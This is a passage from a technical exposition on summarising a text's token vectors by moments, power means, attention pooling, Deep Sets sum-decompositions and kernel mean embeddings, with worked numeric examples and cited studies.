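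These examples are artificial. When three real features tend to occur together, the pairwise statistics will often show part of that pattern. A contextual model may also have already combined two of the features into one. If it has a single feature for "negated praise", M can record whether that feature occurs in a word about the acting.

### Skewness

We can turn the same tokens into single numbers by scoring them along a direction. With features of 0 and 1 and the direction (4, 2, 1), the tokens of D score 0, 3, 5 and 6, and those of C score 1, 2, 4 and 7.

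| Scores | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 70 | 368 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 14 | 70 | 416 |

The difference of 48 comes entirely from the token (1, 1, 1). Expanding (4a + 2b + c)³ gives 48abc plus terms that involve at most two features and have the same total in both sequences.

Skewness is the third moment of a score after subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s:

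skewness = average over tokens of ((score − m)/s)³.

The skewness is about −0.5 for the scores 0, 3, 5, 6, where the lowest score is farthest from the mean, and about 0.5 for 1, 2, 4, 7, where the highest is. The two sets are mirror images, since subtracting each score from 7 turns one into the other. Their even moments around the mean, including the fourth, are therefore equal, and only an odd moment can distinguish them.

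*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) measures how strongly each component of a language model's neurons promotes or suppresses every word in the vocabulary, then classifies the component by the sign of the skewness of these values. Positive skewness indicates that the component mainly promotes a few words, and negative skewness that it mainly suppresses a few.

### Kurtosis and one large token

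Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the third. Researchers usually subtract 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution:

excess kurtosis = average over tokens of ((score − m)/s)⁴ − 3.

Excess kurtosis is high when a few extreme scores account for most of the variance. The earlier sequence, with 999 tokens at 0 and one at 10, has the same mean and variance as a sequence with 500 tokens at about 0.326 and 500 at about −0.306. The first sequence has an excess kurtosis of 995 and an average fourth power of 10, while the second has an excess kurtosis of −2 and an average fourth power of 0.01.

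Skewness would also distinguish these two sequences, but large scores in opposite directions can cancel out. If one token scores 10, another scores −10 and the rest score 0, the skewness is zero but the kurtosis is very high.

The fourth moment also limits how large the highest score can be. Let m_2 and m_4 be the average square and average fourth power, and let S be the largest absolute score. No fourth power is more than S² times the corresponding square, and one token alone contributes S⁴/T to m_4. Therefore

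√(m_4/m_2) ≤ S ≤ (T m_4)^¼.

Suppose 500 of the 999 ordinary tokens score 0.2 instead of 0. If scores can be negative, the mean and variance only show that the largest absolute score is between about 0.35 and 10.5. The second and fourth moments narrow this range to between 9.1 and just above 10.

Higher powers also make a high-scoring token easier to detect in noise. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 1, and the other scores are normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Measured in standard deviations of each average, the token shifts the mean by 0.16, the average square by 0.56, the average cube by about 1.0 and the average fourth power by about 2.0. This advantage depends on the noise being normal, because noise with more extreme values makes the averages of higher powers much less stable.

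The sensitivity to large scores is a problem when the token with the largest vector is irrelevant. A starting marker whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others can contribute a trillion times as much to a fourth moment as one of them. Even ordinary scores can cause overflow. The largest number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504, so a score of 16 is already too large to raise to the fourth power.

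### From the average to the maximum

A power mean raises the scores to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. When the scores are absolute values, it approaches the maximum as p grows, because the largest score accounts for more and more of the average.

| Power p | 999 tokens at 0, one at 10 | 500 tokens at 0.326, 500 at −0.306 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
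| 4 | 1.78 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 9.33 | 0.324 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.326 |

The power mean lies between S/T^(1/p) and the maximum, S. As p grows, T^(1/p) approaches 1, so the lower bound approaches S. For T = 1,000 tokens, T^(1/p) is still about 2 at p = 10, so a power mean needs a high power to get close to the maximum of a long text.

Rücklé, Eger and colleagues (2018), in *Concatenated Power Mean Word Embeddings as Universal Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations*, used this idea to improve averages of fixed word vectors. They joined the minimum, mean and maximum of each coordinate into one longer vector, treating them as power means with p = −∞, 1 and ∞. Across nine classification tasks, this raised the average score from 77.2 to 77.9 for GloVe word vectors and from 74.1 to 77.6 for Attract-Repel vectors.

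Joining the minimum, mean and maximum of GloVe vectors gives a vector three times as long as the mean alone. Joining the plain means from three different sets of word vectors gives the same length and did better, so power means were not always the best use of the extra length.

In a test of transfer from English to German and French, adding the power mean with p = 3 to the minimum, mean and maximum raised average performance from 73.2 to 73.6, while adding p = 2 raised it to 73.4. Rücklé and colleagues prefer odd powers because even powers lose the sign of a score, but the 0.2-point difference between p = 3 and p = 2 is too small to be good evidence for this. Adding p = −1 lowered average performance to 59.9. This power mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/score, which can change wildly when scores are close to zero or have different signs.

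Power means of single coordinates also cannot show which features occur together. The earlier sequences A, with tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B, with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have one score of 1 and one score of 0 in each coordinate, so every coordinate-wise power mean is the same for both, as are the minimum and maximum.

### When do all the moments determine the distribution?

The full list of moments determines the empirical distribution of a finite text's token vectors. Suppose two texts have n distinct token vectors between them. For each of these vectors, there is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that equals 1 at that vector and 0 at the others. Its average over a text's tokens is the share of tokens with that vector. The moments up to order n − 1 determine this average, so if the two texts have the same moments up to that order, they contain every vector in the same proportion.

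The moments also determine any distribution over a bounded range, even one with infinitely many possible values. Polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded range as closely as we like. The moments therefore determine the average of every continuous function, and those averages determine the distribution.

Without a bound, two different distributions can share all their moments. The standard example is the lognormal distribution, the distribution of X = exp(Z) when Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its moment of order k is exp(k²/2). Multiplying its density by

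1 + sin(2π log x)

gives a different distribution with the same moments. To see why, note that the change in moment k is the average of exp(kZ) sin(2πZ), which equals exp(k²/2 − 2π²) sin(2πk). This is zero for every whole number k.

A single text cannot cause this problem, but it could matter if one treats token vectors as samples from an unbounded distribution with many extreme values. In practice, the size of the higher moments is a more immediate obstacle, so one might use only the average of (a·x_t)³ or (a·x_t)⁴ for a few directions a.

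### What a Gaussian assumption hides

Researchers often stop at μ and Σ and treat the tokens as if they came from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian assumes the least about everything else, in the sense that it has the largest entropy. The entropy of a density p is

h(p) = −∫ p log p.

Let g be the Gaussian density and p any other density with the same mean and covariance. The logarithm of g is a quadratic polynomial, so it has the same average under p as under g. Subtracting the entropies gives

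h(g) − h(p) = ∫ p log(p/g).

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The Gaussian still assumes specific higher moments, with zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis in every direction. In the sequence with a single score of 10, that score lies almost 32 standard deviations from the mean, so the matching Gaussian would practically never produce it. *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (2019) similarly criticizes Gaussian learning models for assuming the shape of a distribution instead of learning it.

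In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested how much the first two moments preserve in images. For each class of images, they generated synthetic images with the same mean and covariance that were otherwise as random as the range of pixel values allowed. The synthetic handwritten digits were clearly recognizable, but the images generated from CIFAR-10 photographs looked nothing like their classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks.

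Image classifiers trained on real photographs did well on synthetic data of this kind early in training, but later lost this ability as they became sensitive to higher-order statistics. This result concerns moments of pixels across many images, so it does not show how much information the higher moments of a text's tokens contain. It does show that the mean and covariance can be nearly sufficient for one kind of data and inadequate for another.

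The distance that Hara and colleagues use to compare texts depends on the same Gaussian assumption. It is zero between the set of scores 0, 3, 5, 6 and the set 1, 2, 4, 7 because the two sets have the same mean and variance. The true squared Wasserstein distance is 1, since every score has to move by 1. Hara and colleagues acknowledge that third and higher moments may contain further information and leave them to future work.

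### Attention pooling contains every moment

Attention pooling looks like a weighted version of the mean, but it also depends on the covariance and all higher moments. To see this, define

K(q) = log(average over tokens of exp(q·x_t)).

Differentiating with respect to the query q gives

a(q) = (average of exp(q·x_t) x_t) / (average of exp(q·x_t)),

which is exactly the attention-pooled vector. At q = 0, every token has the same weight and the result is μ. Differentiating once more at q = 0 gives M − μμ', which is Σ. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Read Everything*, use this identity to add information about covariance to a cheaper form of attention. Continuing the expansion gives

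a(q) = μ + Σq + ½ average of (q·(x_t − μ))² (x_t − μ) + …

The next term after Σq contains the third moment around the mean, and later terms bring in the higher orders.

Sequences C and D show the effect of the third moment. With features of −1 and 1 and the query q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), μ is zero and Σq is 0.1 in each coordinate for both sequences. The third-moment term adds 0.01 for C and subtracts 0.01 for D. The exact results are 0.1095 for C and 0.0898 for D. A single attention query can therefore distinguish C from D, which no probe on μ and M can do.

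The expansion also shows what an attention probe computes when its query is short. If the probe multiplies the pooled vector by weights v, its score is approximately

v·μ + v'Σq.

The second term is the covariance between the tokens' scores along v and along q. Each attention head adds one such learned covariance to a probe on the mean. EleutherAI starts training with q = 0, so its attention probe starts as a mean probe, apart from a separate term for token position. On one of its two groups of datasets, a single head gave mixed results compared with mean probes, while eight heads mostly did better. That fits the expansion, but the improvement could also come from the extra heads' additional parameters.

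Such comparisons can also depend on how easily a model trains. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), a small version of the time-series model MOMENT scored 93.6 on the FordA dataset with attention pooling, 92.9 with the sum and 88.1 with the average. All series in FordA have the same length, so the sum is the average multiplied by a constant and contains the same information.

For longer query vectors, the first few terms can be misleading. In the three-token sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2), a query of (2, 0) gives μ + Σq = (2.33, 1.67). This cannot be a weighted average of the tokens, because no token has a first coordinate above 2. The exact result is (1.85, 1.75). Le and colleagues caution that their use of the covariance with trained queries is a heuristic.

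*COBS* (Tian, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost by stopping at the second moment. To generate each new token, a language model compares a query q with the stored vectors, called keys, of all earlier tokens. The model can save time by dividing the keys into blocks and reading only the blocks with the largest total of exp(q·x_t), where x_t now stands for a key. The logarithm of this total is K(q) plus the logarithm of the block size, so the model can estimate it from a block's moments without reading every key.

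They used blocks of 32 keys and tested models of about 1.2 billion parameters on RULER, a benchmark that mainly tests whether a model can find information in a long text. Each text had about 32,000 tokens.

| Information used to choose the blocks | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5554 |
| Mean and 4 directions of the covariance | 0.8238 |
| Mean and 8 directions | 0.8539 |
| Mean and 16 directions | 0.8006 |
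| Mean and all 31 directions | 0.8135 |
| Exact total | 0.9010 |

The covariance of 32 keys has nonzero variance in at most 31 directions, so the row with 31 directions uses all of Σ. Its estimate, q·μ + ½q'Σq, would equal K(q) if the keys were Gaussian. The remaining gap to the exact total should therefore come from third and higher moments, apart from differences between separately trained models.

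Adding covariance directions beyond the eighth made the results worse. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variance term, which is never negative and so can favour a block whose keys vary strongly but do not match the query.

Suppose 31 keys in a block score 0 and one scores 8. The exact K(q) is 4.54, and the estimate from the mean and variance is 1.22. If the unusual key scores −8 instead, the exact value is −0.03 and the estimate is 0.72. The third moment has opposite signs in the two blocks, and including it changes the estimates to 3.64 and −1.70. The estimates now differ much more between the blocks, as the exact values do, but the second is too low.

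Another way to reduce the error is to expand around a query close to the ones in use instead of around zero. *Multipole Semantic Attention* (Mitchell and Kersting, 2025) groups similar queries and, for the query at the centre of each group, calculates the attention-weighted mean of each cluster of keys. The approximation then has to cover only the small differences between queries in the same group. In a one-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error of the cluster summaries by a factor of 3.7 to 5.6 compared with grouping only the keys.

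## How many pooled numbers identify a set of tokens?

A pooled summary that adds up a continuous function of each token needs at least Td numbers to identify the T token vectors of a text, apart from their order. The token matrix X contains the same number of entries. About 2Td numbers are always enough. These results come from research on neural networks that take sets as input, such as the points of a 3D scan.

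### The Deep Sets theorem

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied permutation-invariant functions, whose output does not depend on the order of the inputs. They looked for a way to write every such function as

f(x_1, …, x_T) = ρ(φ(x_1) + … + φ(x_T)).

Here φ turns each item into a list of L numbers. Adding these lists gives the pooled vector, and ρ computes the output from it. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, call this form a sum-decomposition. For example, φ(x) = (1, x) gives the number of items and their total, and ρ can divide the total by the number of items to get the average.

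Any function of this form is permutation-invariant, because reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it. To show that every permutation-invariant function f has this form, we only need a φ whose sum over the elements of a set identifies that set. Then ρ can recover the set from the sum and apply f to it. The same φ works for every f, so only ρ has to depend on f.

How large L must be depends on the assumptions:

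- If the items come from a countable list and none repeats, Zaheer and colleagues need only L = 1.
- For exactly T numbers between 0 and 1 and a continuous f, they use L = T + 1, with φ and ρ also continuous.
- For exactly T real numbers, Wagstaff and colleagues reduce this to L = T.
- For at most T numbers between 0 and 1, they also need only L = T.

For sets of exactly T vectors from a bounded, closed region, Zaheer and colleagues prove only that a sum-decomposition can approximate f as closely as one likes.

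### Identifying numbers by their power sums

The proof for T real numbers uses their power sums,

s_k = x_1^k + … + x_T^k.

The first T power sums determine the numbers. To see this, consider the polynomial whose roots are the numbers:

(z − x_1)(z − x_2)…(z − x_T) = z^T − e_1 z^(T−1) + e_2 z^(T−2) − … ± e_T.

The coefficient e_k is the sum of all products of k of the numbers. Newton's identities calculate these coefficients from the power sums:

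- e_1 = s_1
- e_2 = (e_1 s_1 − s_2)/2
- e_3 = (e_2 s_1 − e_1 s_2 + s_3)/3

and so on up to e_T. The first T power sums therefore determine the polynomial, and the polynomial determines its roots, including any repeats. The roots also change continuously with the coefficients, so ρ is continuous whenever f is.

With two numbers, s_1² = s_2 + 2x_1x_2, so x_1x_2 = (s_1² − s_2)/2. The numbers are the roots of z² − s_1z + (s_1² − s_2)/2, which are

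(s_1 ± √(2s_2 − s_1²)) / 2.

If s_1 = 7 and s_2 = 29, the square root is 3 and the numbers are 5 and 2. These are the mean plus and minus the standard deviation, 3.5 ± 1.5.

Zaheer and colleagues calculate an example function, x_1x_2(x_1 + x_2 + 3), from three power sums. Two are enough, since the function equals (s_1² − s_2)(s_1 + 3)/2. For x_1 = 5 and x_2 = 2, both formulas give 100.

They needed T + 1 numbers because they also included s_0, the sum of x^0 = 1 over all items. This sum is always T, so it adds no information when the set size is fixed. For smaller sets, Wagstaff and colleagues fill the empty places with a constant c outside the range of the data. They subtract the constant's contribution by using φ_k(x) = x^k − c^k, so the sums run only over the real items but still determine how many there are.

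Knowing T also reduces the number of moments needed to tell two texts apart. If two texts have T token vectors each and none in common, they contain 2T distinct vectors, so the general argument in the previous section needs moments up to order 2T − 1. Moments up to order T are enough if we know that both texts have T tokens.

### Why one number is not enough in practice

The result with L = 1 seems to make a larger L unnecessary. Zaheer and colleagues number the possible items 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give item c the value 4^(−c). When the sum is written in base 4, the c-th digit after the point is 1 if the set contains item c and 0 if it does not. Wagstaff and colleagues extend this to finite multisets by giving each item minus the logarithm of a different prime. The sum is minus the logarithm of the product of these primes, and each product has only one prime factorization, so the sum identifies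 the multiset.

A computer could not use the first code even for an ordinary vocabulary. The 50,000th word would change the sum by about 10^(−30,103), while the smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10^(−324). Wagstaff and colleagues make the same point with a set of images.

The underlying problem is that ρ must give different outputs for inputs that are almost identical. Neural networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions, and the universal approximation theorem covers only continuous functions. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that no choice of code can solve this in general. When the items are rational numbers, some functions have a sum-decomposition with L = 1 only if φ is discontinuous at every point.

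Limited precision also prevents a single number from identifying the tokens. There are about 2^1,036 multisets of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so telling them all apart takes at least 33 numbers of 32 bits each.

### Why T numbers are necessary

If φ and ρ must be continuous, L = T is the smallest dimension that works for every continuous function of T real numbers. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that a smaller L fails for the maximum. Suppose ρ can calculate the maximum from the sum of φ for sets of every size up to T. Two sets with the same sum then have the same maximum. Removing it from both leaves smaller sets that also have equal sums, so their maxima agree too. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical, so the sum identifies every set. But any continuous function from T dimensions to fewer sends two different points to the same place, so L must be at least T.

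This proof rules out an exact calculation, but an approximation might need fewer numbers. The maximum itself needs only one, as Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues show in their later paper, *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021). The formula

(1/a) log(exp(ax_1) + … + exp(ax_T))

is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (log T)/a. For 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 and an error of at most 0.01, a must be about 691. The sum can then reach about 10^303, which fits into 64-bit arithmetic but not into the shorter formats that neural networks usually use.

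Other functions cannot even be approximated well, such as the distance between two numbers in [−1, 1] when φ returns a single number. Because φ is continuous, it must take the value halfway between φ(−1) and φ(1) at some point c. The pairs (−1, 1) and (c, c) then have the same sum, so ρ must return the same value for both. But the distance is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so ρ is off by at least 1 for one of them. Its worst-case error is therefore no smaller than that of a function that always returns 1.

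Wagstaff and colleagues extend this argument to any T. They sort the numbers from largest to smallest, then alternately add and subtract them. If φ is continuous and there are only T − 1 pooled numbers, two sets exist with the same pooled numbers, although one has the largest possible alternating sum and the other has the smallest. For example, the sets 1, 0, 0, −1 and 1/√2, 1/√2, −1/√2, −1/√2 have the same first three power sums, but their alternating sums are 2 and 0.

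Many functions need far fewer than T numbers, and real data may make a task easier. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the median of sets drawn from a uniform, normal or gamma distribution. For each set size, the error fell as L increased, then levelled off at a value of L below T. That value grew roughly in proportion to T. The researchers suggest that the networks learned to estimate the median of a typical sample, which doesn't require identifying every number in it.

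### From numbers to vectors

For token vectors, one could calculate T power sums for each coordinate separately. These sums identify the values in each column of X but, like the power means in the previous section, they don't identify which values belong to the same token.

Including products of different coordinates in φ solves this problem. If φ contains every product of coordinates up to degree T, its sums determine the power sums of the scores a·x_t along every direction a. These power sums determine the scores, and the scores in all directions determine the vectors. For two tokens of width 2, φ has five entries: the two coordinates, their squares and their product. In general it has C(T + d, d) − 1 entries, which quickly becomes very large as T and d grow.

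Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) show in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* that a limited number of directions is enough. They score each token along K fixed directions and calculate T power sums for each direction. With suitable directions, at most T⁵d² numbers in total are enough to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function exactly. The method needs at least T(d + 1) numbers, whatever the directions. If φ uses exponentials exp(v·x) instead of powers, the upper bound falls to T⁴d² and the lower bound to Td.

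*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) lowers the upper bound to 2Td + 1 for sets of at most T vectors. Its φ is an ordinary neural network layer, σ(Ax + b), with random weights A and b. Almost any choice of weights works if the activation function σ is not a polynomial and is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The sigmoid and tanh both qualify.

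The proof has two steps. First, for any two different multisets, some neuron σ(a·x + b) has different sums over them. If every neuron had the same sum over both multisets, so would every network made of such neurons. These networks can approximate every continuous function, so the multisets would have to be identical.

The second step, the finite witness theorem, shows that a limited number of random neurons can replace all possible ones. Roughly, describing two multisets takes 2Td numbers, so the pairs that might be confused form a family with 2Td dimensions. Each random neuron reduces the dimension of the remaining family by at least one. After 2Td neurons only isolated pairs are left, and one more neuron separates those.

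The table compares the bounds for three sizes.

| Pooled numbers | T = 10, d = 10 | T = 100, d = 100 | T = 1,000, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products up to degree T | 184,755 | 9 × 10^58 | more than 10^1,000 |
| Powers along chosen directions (T⁵d²) | 10^7 | 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Exponentials (T⁴d²) | 10^6 | 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Random analytic neurons (2Td + 1) | 201 | 20,001 | 8,192,001 |
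| Minimum for any continuous φ (Td) | 100 | 10,000 | 4,096,000 |

For small sets, the polynomial bounds that Wang and colleagues prove are larger than the combinatorial count they improve on. The bounds give a number of features that is guaranteed to be enough, but fewer may also work.

Whether pooled features identify a set of tokens depends on their kind as well as their number. At width 4,096, the second moment M has 8,390,656 distinct entries, more than the 8,192,001 random neurons that would identify 1,000 tokens. But M and μ together leave 498,501 free parameters in X, because M contains only products of two coordinates.

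The random neurons must also have a suitable activation function. The popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails for any finite number of neurons. Each neuron is linear except at one boundary, so there is always a small region that no boundary crosses. Within that region, each neuron's outputs for the tokens c − δ and c + δ have the same sum as its outputs for two tokens equal to c.

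These results concern sums, but Amir and colleagues also cover weighted points, which include averages. If a text has at most T distinct token vectors, the average outputs of 2T(d + 1) + 1 random neurons identify its empirical distribution, meaning which vectors occur and in what proportions. If the possible vectors form a countable list, such as a vocabulary of fixed word vectors, the summed output of one random neuron is enough to identify the word counts. Again, this may require far more precision than a computer has.

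### Why identification can be unstable

A summary can identify every multiset and still be useless for recovering it from slightly noisy numbers. Suppose one text has two tokens with score c, and in another these scores are c − δ and c + δ. For a smooth φ, the sum changes by

φ(c + δ) + φ(c − δ) − 2φ(c) ≈ φ''(c)δ².

If two equal scores move apart, one up by δ and the other down by δ, the first power sum (the sum of the scores) stays the same and the second (the sum of their squares) increases by 2δ². Moving each score by 0.01 therefore changes the second sum by only 0.0002, so an error of that size in the sum can cause an error of 0.01 in the recovered scores.

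Amir and colleagues prove that this happens with any pooled sum. They call a summary bi-Lipschitz if the distance between two summaries is always within fixed factors of the distance between the multisets, and they show that no sum of φ is bi-Lipschitz. Using a φ with corners doesn't help, because a φ that changes at a limited rate must still be differentiable almost everywhere, and at any point c where it is differentiable, the change in the sum shrinks faster than δ.

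Recovering scores from their power sums becomes much less stable as the text gets longer. One example uses two sets of T scores, cos(2πk/T) and cos((2k + 1)π/T), where k runs from 0 to T − 1. For T = 4, these are the two sets in the earlier example. Their first T − 1 power sums are the same, and the T-th differs by T/2^(T−2). For 50 tokens, some scores differ by about 0.06 between the sets, but the 50th power sum, which is close to 5.6, differs by only 1.8 × 10^(−13), and standard 32-bit arithmetic would round that difference away.

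For single scores, a sorted list avoids this problem. It also has T numbers, and if no score moves by more than a small amount, no entry in the list does either. For vectors, no continuous rule can put every set in order. Wagstaff and colleagues show this by rotating two points around their midpoint. After half a turn the points have swapped places, so the set is the same as before and the rule must list it in the same order. At some moment during the turn, the rule must suddenly switch which point comes first. Amir and colleagues note that some summaries based on sorting still identify sets of vectors and are bi-Lipschitz.

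Many probes can work despite this instability, because they need only one property of the text rather than all its token vectors. But the instability means we can infer little from a proof of identification about which properties a probe can learn from limited data.

### Sum, mean or maximum?

If every set has exactly T items, the sum is T times the mean, so the theorems apply to both. If set sizes vary and the items a and b are represented by one-hot vectors, the sum gives the count of each item, while the mean gives only their proportions.

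| Multiset | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| a, b, b | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| a, a, b, b, b, b | (2, 4) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

The sum distinguishes all three multisets, the mean cannot distinguish the last two, and the maximum cannot distinguish any of them. Xu and colleagues found the same ranking for graph networks.

Some tasks depend on the number of items, T. Zaheer and colleagues trained a network with sum pooling to add lists of at most 10 digits, then tested it on lists of up to 100. It did much better on the longer lists than two kinds of recurrent network. A network that averaged φ could not solve this task without knowing T.

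The maximum has a further limitation when the items are not one-hot. Each of its L coordinates comes from one item, so at most L items determine the result, and removing any others does not change the maximum.

But the most expressive pooling is not always the most accurate. Zaheer and colleagues report that a maximum did better than a sum "in some applications" when they used it inside a layer that produces one output per item. *Representation Learning with Multisets* (2019) describes their result without these two limits.

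### What the theorems mean for a probe

A Deep Sets network learns both φ and ρ, but a probe on the mean of a language model's token vectors learns only ρ, because the vectors are already fixed. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a probe, however powerful, can compute a given function of the tokens. For example, a learned φ could multiply two coordinates before averaging, but no ρ can recover the average product from the mean of the original vectors.

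One of Zaheer and colleagues' experiments shows why learning φ matters. Each input was a set of 300 to 500 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero, and the network had to predict the entropy of the first coordinate. This entropy is ½ log(2πev), where v is the coordinate's variance. The mean of the points is close to zero whatever the variance is, so a probe on the mean would get almost no information about the entropy. A network that learns φ can solve the task by squaring each point's first coordinate before summing.

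Learning φ also takes data. Zaheer and colleagues compared their network with a method that uses a fixed measure of similarity between points. The fixed method did better when there were few training sets, while the network did much better on high-dimensional problems with many training sets. Probes are often trained on few labelled texts, which is a reason to choose φ in advance, for example by using the second moment.

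The lower bounds don't directly apply to a language model's token vectors either. They assume that φ takes one item as input, but a contextual model computes each vector from many tokens. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that if φ takes all T items as input, one pooled number is enough for any continuous function, because φ can compute the function itself. Similarly, if a language model has stored the answer to a question in every token vector, the mean preserves it along one direction.

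If the model has not done this, one can add a layer between the token vectors and the pooling step. The layer can be trained, or random and fixed as in Amir and colleagues' theorem. A layer with far fewer than 2Td neurons will not identify every token, but the average of its outputs can still contain information that the mean of the original vectors lacks.

Moment Pooling, which Gambhir, Osathapan and Thaler proposed in 2024, combines a learned φ with higher moments. It pools the L outputs of φ and their products up to order k, which gives C(L + k, k) − 1 numbers. With eight outputs, that is 44 numbers for k = 2 and 164 for k = 3, so a φ with few outputs can produce a much larger summary.

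The products' only benefit is that φ does not have to learn multiplication. They do not make the method more expressive than Deep Sets, because a φ with 164 outputs could compute them itself. They also cannot make up for a φ with too few outputs. If φ has one output, the first T power sums identify the T scores, but a continuous φ must give the same score to some different token vectors.

Goodfire's covariance pooling follows a similar plan, but its learned projections are linear, so it cannot go beyond products of two linear features.

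## Can one average capture the whole distribution?

One average can determine the whole empirical distribution of a text's token vectors if it includes enough nonlinear features of each token. In the previous section, the number of features needed grew with the length of the text. Kernel methods can use an infinite set of features that works for texts of any length, and they can compare two averages without calculating the features.

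### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map φ turns a token vector into a new list of numbers. For example, it could turn the token (p, q) into

φ(p, q) = (p², q², √2 pq).

φ maps the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 1) to (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), whose dot product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The dot product of the original tokens is 5, and its square is also 25. This equality holds for any two tokens, so we can calculate φ(x)·φ(y) as (x·y)² without computing the features.

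A kernel is a function k(x, y) that equals φ(x)·φ(y) for some feature map φ. A symmetric function is a kernel exactly when the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is nonnegative for every choice of tokens x_i and coefficients c_i. Every kernel meets this condition because the sum is the squared length of Σ_i c_i φ(x_i). Conversely, by a classical theorem, every symmetric function that meets the condition has a suitable φ.

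The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between tokens x and y. It equals 1 for identical tokens, 0.61 for tokens a distance σ apart, and nearly 0 for distant ones. The Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖_1/σ), where ‖x − y‖_1 is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Both kernels have infinitely many features.

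### The distance between two averages

The kernel mean embedding of a text X is the average of its tokens' features:

Φ_X = average over tokens of φ(x_t).

The kernel mean embedding is an ordinary pooled mean, taken after φ. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) reviews its theory and uses, and also describes it as a function whose value at each point z is the average of k(x_t, z) over the tokens. With a Gaussian kernel, this function is the average of smooth bumps centered at each token, much like a smoothed histogram.

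The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance ‖Φ_X − Φ_Y‖ between two embeddings. It gets its name because it also equals the largest difference between the two texts' averages of a function w·φ(x), over all weight vectors w of length at most 1.

Expanding the squared distance gives three dot products of averages, each of which is an average over pairs of tokens:

MMD² = average of k(x_s, x_t) − 2 × average of k(x_s, y_t) + average of k(y_s, y_t).

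We can test the formula on the earlier sequences A, with tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B, with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the kernel (x·y)², the average over pairs is 1 within A, 1/2 within B and 1/2 between A and B. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 1/2 − 2(1/2) = 1/2, even though A and B have the same mean.

### From kernels to moments

The kernel determines which moments the MMD compares. With the linear kernel x·y, the feature map leaves each token unchanged, so Φ_X is the mean μ. With the kernel (x·y)², the feature map can be the outer product xx', because multiplying the matching entries of xx' and yy' and adding the results gives (x·y)². Φ_X is then the second moment M.

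Adding 1 before squaring combines the two, since

(1 + x·y)² = 1 + 2(x·y) + (x·y)².

The constant 1 contributes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 to the squared MMD. The other terms contribute the squared distance between the second moments plus twice the squared distance between the means. In this table, M³ is the third moment, and the norm of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Kernel | Squared MMD |
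|---|---|
| x·y | ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² |
| (x·y)² | ‖M_X − M_Y‖² |
| (1 + x·y)² | 2‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + ‖M_X − M_Y‖² |
| (1 + x·y)³ | 3‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + 3‖M_X − M_Y‖² + ‖M³_X − M³_Y‖² |

A polynomial kernel of degree p cannot detect any difference that first appears in moment p + 1. The kernel exp(x·y) has no such limit, because its power series contains every power of x·y. Its squared MMD is the sum, over all k, of 1/k! times the squared distance between the k-th moments. Its embedding is the function that maps q to the average of exp(q·x_t). The logarithm of this function is the K(q) from the discussion of attention pooling.

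The exponential kernel separates all distributions over a bounded range, meaning that any two different distributions have different averages of exp(q·x) for at least one q. Over an unbounded range, this average can be infinite even when every moment is finite, as with the lognormal distribution.

### Why the Gaussian kernel separates all distributions

The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem by averaging waves instead of powers. If w is a random vector whose coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ, then

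exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)) = average over w of cos(w·(x − y)).

Bochner's theorem gives a similar formula for every continuous kernel that depends only on x − y. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the squared MMD is an average over w of the sum of two squared differences, one between the two texts' averages of cos(w·x) and the other between their averages of sin(w·x).

The random vector w can take any value, so the MMD is zero only if these averages agree for every w. Together, these averages form the characteristic function, which determines the distribution. Two distributions therefore have the same Gaussian embedding only if they are identical. A kernel with this property is called characteristic. The Laplacian kernel is also characteristic, and both kernels distinguish even the two distributions from the earlier lognormal example, which share all their moments.

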